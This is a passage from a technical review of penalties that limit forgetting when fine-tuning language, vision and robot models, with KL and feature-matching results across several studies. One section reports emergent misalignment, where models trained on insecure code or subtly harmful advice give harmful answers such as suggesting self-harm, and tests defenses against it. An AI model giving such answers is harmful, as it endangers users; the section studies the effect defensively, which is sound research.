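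| Probe | Training accuracy, no penalty | Training accuracy, penalised | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The features support the task |
| Low | High | High | The information is there in another form, or the encoder has room to add it |
| Low | High | Low | The features lack something the task needs |
| High | High | Low | λ is too large, or the penalised run needs different training settings |
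| Any | Low | Low | The labels, the optimiser or the size of the model is at fault |

In the city experiment, Yang and Park fitted a probe to each pretrained model's internal state at the point where the answer should begin. The probe's score had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy on mixed questions after penalised fine-tuning. The top tenth of models by probe score included seven of the 15 that did best after ordinary fine-tuning, while the tenth with the lowest pretraining loss included only two. Probing therefore helped in choosing among models but missed more than half of the best ones.

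Accuracy on the fine-tuning task under the penalty was a better predictor of which models generalised. A randomly chosen model that generalised had higher accuracy than a randomly chosen one that did not about 95% of the time, and a cut-off at 70% accuracy separated the two groups fairly well. Other tasks would need their own cut-offs. Accuracy after the first 4% of ordinary fine-tuning takes less compute to measure, and it also tended to be higher in models that later generalised.

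If the pattern suggests that features are missing, the simplest remedy is often to try another pretrained encoder, since training one probe per candidate takes little compute. A stronger model of the same kind can also serve as the teacher. In the Pythia experiments, a stronger teacher worked only with a fairly weak penalty on deep layers, and it left the poor city models far below the 90% that correct coordinates made possible.

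Training on more data may not be enough to add features that the pretrained model lacks. Yang and Park pretrained some models on text that never related the Americas to the rest of the world, then trained them further on those relations. None of the 25 runs exceeded the threshold for generalisation on the angle task. When one encoder cannot hold both the old and the new features, fine-tuning a separate copy for the new task avoids the conflict, but requires storing a second model and deciding which one should handle each input.

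## Applying the same penalties to language models

A language model uses the same output layer for every task. Whether the text is arithmetic, French or medical advice, the model gives each token (a word or part of one) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Fine-tuning therefore needs no new output layer, and the fine-tuned model's predictions can be compared directly with the pretrained model's. Most penalties for language models compare these predictions instead of features.

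### Matching next-token probabilities

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence that CAR-FT applies to image contexts, Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), where pᵢ and qᵢ are now the teacher's and the model's probabilities for the next token. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the model gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. If the model gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence is 0.144, and it grows without limit as the model's probability for the second token approaches zero. The penalty is the average divergence over all positions in the text.

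The task loss at each position is −log q for the correct token, which alone pushes that token's probability towards one. With a KL penalty of strength λ, the lowest total loss at a single position comes at

q = [1/(1 + λ)] × (all probability on the correct token) + [λ/(1 + λ)] × p.

This is the same mixture of old and new that a feature penalty gives in the linear model. If the teacher assigns 90% probability to an old answer and almost none to the new one, then at λ = 1 the model ends up with 50% on the new answer and 45% on the old. At λ = 2 it ends up with 33% on the new and 60% on the old, so the old answer remains the most likely however long training lasts.

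The penalty's effect also depends on the text used to compare the two models. If that text is the training answers, the penalty compares predictions that follow words from those answers, but in use the fine-tuned model predicts each word from words it has generated itself. An *on-policy* penalty instead has the fine-tuned model answer each training question and compares the two models' predictions along that answer. This takes more computation because the model has to generate text one token at a time during training.

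### How new facts displace old ones

Kaplan and colleagues used a KL penalty on fixed texts to study why fine-tuning makes language models hallucinate. They counted a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model had answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. The questions were about simple facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in. They asked the model each question under 20 prompts and sorted the facts by how reliably it answered. They then trained it on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it didn't know, and tested it on facts it knew well that were not in the training set.

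In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on those other facts first rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed high when the training set contained only known facts, so the new facts caused the drop.

The penalty reduced the drop to about two points, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. In two larger models, with seven and eight billion parameters, accuracy on well-known facts ended at 85–86% without the penalty and about 95% with it. Training on known facts alone gave 95–97%, so the penalty prevented roughly 80% of the forgetting.

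The penalty helped more with facts that these two models knew less firmly, which they answered correctly under some prompts but not others. Without the penalty, accuracy on these facts fell by 18 to 19 points, and adding it prevented about 90% of that loss. The penalty did not help with the most weakly held facts, which the 1.5-billion-parameter model never gave as its first answer in the initial test. Accuracy on those facts was about 15% and changed little with or without the penalty.

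The fixed teacher is a copy of the model after one epoch of training on known facts, which taught it the format. When the untouched model was the teacher instead, the student learned new facts more slowly and ended with lower accuracy on old ones. Using copies from later epochs as teachers also preserved old facts less well.

Kaplan and colleagues next tested what makes a new fact harmful. They invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some of the places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", while others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After the model learned a million facts about the name-like places, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. A million facts about the random identifiers lowered it by at most four. A shortage of storage space would have caused similar losses in both cases.

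With 10,000 facts, they also varied how closely the invented names resembled real ones inside the pretrained model. The loss rose with the resemblance, from 2.1 points for random identifiers to 3.8 and 7.2 points for the intermediate groups and 10.3 points for the most name-like.

They explain this with a simple model of memory. Each subject x has an internal vector kₓ and each answer y has an output vector u_y. A small training step on a new subject j with answer a changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by

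η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨kⱼ, kₕ⟩,

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average output vector under the model's current predictions. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece too, because the two names have similar internal vectors.

A weight penalty limits the size of the update regardless of this overlap, whereas a KL penalty directly limits changes in the answers' scores. The account doesn't fully explain how the model can still learn the new facts, since the KL penalty acts on their scores too. The mixture formula suggests part of the reason. The task loss alone keeps raising the new answer's score throughout training, but with a moderate penalty it stops rising once the new answer is ahead.

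Matching outputs also kept the features more stable. Kaplan and colleagues measured the cosine distance between the middle-layer features of real places before and after training. The distance rose to about 5% in the first epoch under every condition, as the model learned the format. It kept rising to about 11% with name-like places and no penalty, but stayed near 5% with the penalty or with random identifiers. This fits their claim that overlapping representations cause the forgetting, though the same updates could also cause both the drift and the forgetting.

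Applying the penalty to only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position, about 0.05% of the vocabulary, worked almost as well as applying it to all of them, while applying it to 76 random tokens did nothing. The useful information is in the plausible alternatives, such as other countries where a place might be.

Training only the model's attention layers is a simpler method if the new facts don't matter. It taught the model the question format but almost none of the new facts, and accuracy on old facts stayed at 93%. In a more realistic test on 15,000 general instructions, both this method and the KL penalty protected factual knowledge. The model got 79.5% of the test facts correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 85.2% with the KL penalty and 86.0% with attention-only training. The test had only 229 factual questions, so the difference between the last two is too small to mean much.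 The penalised model followed instructions about as well as the ordinary one, and the attention-only model slightly less well.

### Training answers in the model's own words

Some forgetting comes from how the training answers are written. A token to which the model already assigns probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the task loss, while one at probability 0.01 adds 4.6. An answer in an unfamiliar style can therefore cause large updates even when the model could already produce the same content. If the model first rephrases the answer, most tokens are already likely, and training mainly has to raise the probability of the few that carry new information.

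*RAFT* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combines such rewriting with an on-policy penalty. The original model receives each question with its reference answer and writes its own version of the answer. If the meaning stays close enough to the reference, a second model merges the two answers, and several judge models score the result. The task loss then uses the merged answers. The penalty compares the model in training with the original model on answers that the model in training generates. For this comparison, the original model also receives the merged answer, so its predictions reflect the correct content and not only its old behaviour.

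The table shows results averaged over five subject areas, each with about 2,000 questions. The general score comes from MS-Bench, a set of open-ended questions unrelated to the training.

| Model | Subject accuracy, ordinary | Subject accuracy, RAFT | General score, before | General score, ordinary | General score, RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 12.8 | 17.2 | 68.0 | 61.5 | 66.8 |
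| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.1 | 16.5 | 46.0 | 36.8 | 40.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.1 | 21.6 | 52.5 | 31.5 | 43.2 |

RAFT recovers most of the loss in the first model, about a third in the second and just over half in the third. The paper's headline gain of 23.2% in subject accuracy is a relative increase, equal to 3.4 points in absolute terms. On a test of following formatting instructions, RAFT kept 99.5% of the original score on average, compared with 91.2% for ordinary fine-tuning.

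Rewriting accounts for only part of the improvement. A 2024 method that only rewrites the answers scored slightly lower than ordinary fine-tuning on the general questions for two of the three models. The merged answers did better. In three subject areas with SmolLM3-3B, ordinary training on the merged answers raised the general score by 2 to 3.5 points, and adding the penalty raised it by another 0.5 to 6.5. But the second model writes the merged answers, so they are not purely in the style of the model being trained, and some of their benefit may come from being better answers.

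RAFT also adjusts λ during training to keep the two parts of the loss about equal. In one subject area, this gave 19.7% subject accuracy, compared with 15.0% when λ was fixed at 1, and the general score was almost the same. Scores in that subject area differ in steps of about 1.6 points, which suggests a test set of about 60 questions, so the difference is probably three answers. The averages over all subjects are more reliable. RAFT also takes considerable resources, because it needs a merging model, several judges and newly generated answers at every training step. Li, Shi and colleagues tested it only on small models.

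*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reference answer but softens it, which takes less compute because neither model has to generate text during training. A teacher copy of the model, kept as a moving average of the student, is given the question and the full reference answer and prompted to repeat the answer. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token without seeing the answer in advance. Where the reference answer has "weight", for example, the teacher may also give some probability to "mass", while ordinary training treats every other word as equally wrong.

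They compared this method, GCD, with ordinary fine-tuning and with an on-policy method from Shenfeld and colleagues (2026). In the latter, the student writes answers and a teacher that has seen the reference answer corrects them. The training questions were about news from after the models' pretraining. The general score is the average of five standard benchmarks.

| Model | News, ordinary | News, GCD | News, on-policy | General, before | General, ordinary | General, GCD | General, on-policy |
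|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.75 | 38.00 | 10.25 | 64.39 | 57.44 | 57.90 | 59.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.50 | 38.75 | 7.75 | 62.02 | 54.68 | 54.36 | 57.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.25 | 45.75 | 5.75 | 65.98 | 60.48 | 61.88 | 65.14 |

The on-policy method forgot least, but it learned hardly any news. A model that hasn't been trained on an event writes a wrong answer about it, and the teacher's predictions for the tokens in that answer contain little information about the right one. RAFT avoids this problem by keeping the reference answers in its task loss. GCD learned about as much news as ordinary fine-tuning and forgot nearly as much.

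GCD was more useful for skills that the models partly had already. On tool use and three kinds of science question, it raised average accuracy by 0.6 to 1.8 points over ordinary fine-tuning. After training on tool use, all four models compared also had higher general scores with GCD, but by less than a point each. Softening the targets therefore seems to help learning more than it prevents forgetting.

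Zhu and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning with a KL penalty towards the original model. At λ = 0.1 the model learned the news about as well as without the penalty, but at 0.3 and above it learned much less. Kaplan and colleagues used λ = 1 without such a drop in learning. Their teacher had already learned the question format, and they trained for about 50 epochs. They found that a stronger penalty delays learning new facts, so training with a penalty may need a longer run.

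### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a language model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting self-harm to someone who asked for everyday advice. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*. Forgetting may be part of the cause, because the model loses some of the behaviour its developers had trained into it.

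Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether penalties can prevent emergent misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. Another language model then judged Qwen's answers to general questions and to questions on the training subject. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers with no penalty, with a KL penalty at λ = 0.1, and with LDIFS, which matches internal features at every fifth layer.

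| Training data | General, no penalty | General, KL | General, LDIFS | Same subject, no penalty | Same subject, KL | Same subject, LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 3.64 | 51.60 | 25.69 | 52.98 |
| Legal | 25.29 | 2.21 | 26.75 | 22.73 | 8.73 | 22.03 |
| Medical | 19.75 | 1.58 | 20.21 | 51.73 | 35.77 | 51.27 |
| Security | 26.25 | 2.04 | 24.42 | 16.83 | 6.57 | 17.70 |

The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the harmful answers to general questions in every case. In a model with 32 billion parameters, it removed between 86% and 100% of them. The penalty also reduced how much the model learned from the training data, which the "same subject" columns measure. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a drawback, because a company that offers fine-tuning wants its customers' training to work.

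A weaker penalty sometimes reduces harmful general answers with little effect on the same-subject figure. After training on code, λ = 0.03 cut harmful general answers from 4.01% to 0.54% and left the same-subject figure almost unchanged, at 50.23%. After training on legal advice, 18.38% of general answers were still harmful at the same penalty strength. Each figure comes from a single run.

LDIFS had almost no effect, but this is weak evidence about feature penalties in general. Kaczér and colleagues tried strengths only up to 1.0, and none clearly changed either the harmful answers or what the model learned, so the penalty was probably too weak. Mukhoti and colleagues used a strength of 10 with CLIP, although the two numbers are hard to compare because the features are scaled differently. A useful test would raise the strength until learning begins to suffer and then examine the general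 answers.

The KL penalty also kept the model from learning one harmless task, which was to simplify arithmetic expressions whose symbols have new meanings. In the first of three altered versions, plus and times trade places, so 4 + 2 makes 8. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 30% to 38% of the problems in the altered versions. With the KL penalty, it solved at most 1%, no better than before training. When the symbols kept their usual meanings, the penalised model solved 48.2%, compared with 37.0% after ordinary fine-tuning.

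The original model gives 6 a very high probability as the answer to 4 + 2, so its predictions conflict with the new rule. Yet by the mixture formula, a penalty of 0.1 should still leave the new answer with at least 91% of the probability once training has converged. The standard runs lasted only one epoch, which may not have been long enough to converge. Or the code may sum the divergence over all tokens instead of averaging it, which would make the effective penalty much larger than λ.

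With the same penalty, the model still learned to answer questions about texts in Faroese, a language its training data probably barely covered. Accuracy rose from zero to 44.6%, slightly above the 41.6% from ordinary fine-tuning. The answers are phrases copied from a given text, so the task may conflict less with what the model already does. In a reinforcement learning test on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with a KL penalty of strength 0.1. At strength 1.0, it fell from 66% to 61%.

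Kaczér and colleagues prefer mixing in extra data over adding a penalty to prevent emergent misalignment. They mixed in 5% ordinary, harmless examples, choosing those to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did. This reduced harmful answers to general questions by about as much as the KL penalty, without impairing learning of the training subject or blocking learning of the altered arithmetic. But 11% to 15% of the model's answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with about 2% or less under the KL penalty.

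### Robot policies with a frozen visual teacher

A *vision-language-action model* controls a robot. Developers start with a model that reads images and text and train it to output movements. The original model makes no useful predictions about motor commands, so a penalty has no old outputs to match on the new task. The original model's visual features are a more natural target for the penalty.

*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025) examines how training on robot data affects OpenVLA, a robot model with seven billion parameters. OpenVLA had to put a carrot on the board showing a named symbol, while the image-text model it was built from had to say whether it could see that symbol and where. OpenVLA did much worse than the image-text model on traffic signs, arrows, weather icons and public notices, but just as well on colours. This is probably because robot training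 data contain many colours and few road signs. However, because the two models took different tests, some of the gap may come from the difficulty of turning recognition into movement.

One remedy is to add a feature penalty during further fine-tuning on a particular robot task. At the middle layers, where the model combines vision and language, the penalty pushes the features of each image toward those of a separate, frozen vision model. The frozen model processes the training images once in advance, so the penalty adds little computation. In simulated scenes unlike the training data, the penalty improved the success rate by up to 10% relative to ordinary fine-tuning, which would raise a 50% success rate to at most 55%.

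This teacher can supply features that OpenVLA lost in its earlier robot training, which a penalty towards OpenVLA's own starting point could not do. A stronger teacher helped in the Pythia experiments too. *Learning Geometrically-Grounded Amodal 3D Representations for View-Generalizable Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also trains a robot's encoder to match a frozen teacher that represents three-dimensional shape. It applies the same matching to the features the robot predicts for the next moment, so the penalty also covers how the scene should change after an action.

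Freezing the encoder completely prevents all drift, but the frozen features can lack details that the robot needs. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), freezing a DINOv2 encoder lowered average success on a set of manipulation tasks from 97.0% to 77.2%. An encoder trained from random weights reached 78.1%, so pretraining gave no benefit on these tasks without adaptation.

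In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026), however, frozen DINOv2 features helped when the surroundings changed. At the first level of changed appearance, an agent using them succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 52% for an agent that learned its own features. At the second level, the figures were 65% and 29%. Two other frozen encoders did worse than learned features at the first level. One succeeded at most 47% of the time, and the other, a masked autoencoder, at most 35%. Masked autoencoders also forgot the most in the ImageNet comparison. A feature penalty lets the robot's encoder adapt more than freezing does, but it still needs a suitable teacher.

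### Outputs or features

Matching outputs suits language models better than it suited Li and Hoiem's image classifier, because a language model's predictions carry more information. Each text gives a comparison at every token, and each comparison includes many plausible alternatives. The results of Kaplan and colleagues show that matching outputs can also keep internal features fairly stable. But an output penalty makes it harder to learn any task whose correct answers contradict the teacher's, such as the altered arithmetic.

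A penalty that matches features lets a model's outputs change as long as its internal representation can stay the same. This helps when the model must produce something new from familiar inputs, such as movements from images. But a language model may still lose its old answers, because later layers can change how they use the matched features. This may have happened in three of Yang and Park's city models.

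There is little direct evidence on which kind of penalty works better in language models. Kaczér and colleagues compared both, but their feature penalty was probably too weak for a fair test. Kaplan and colleagues compared output matching with weight penalties but did not test feature penalties. Most of the language models in these studies have eight billion parameters or fewer, and the largest has 32 billion, so the right penalty strengths for much larger models are unknown. The gain on unfamiliar robot scenes was measured in simulation. A fair comparison would train copies of one model on the same new facts, one with each kind of penalty, adjust the penalty strengths until the copies learned equally many, and then count the old facts each copy retained.
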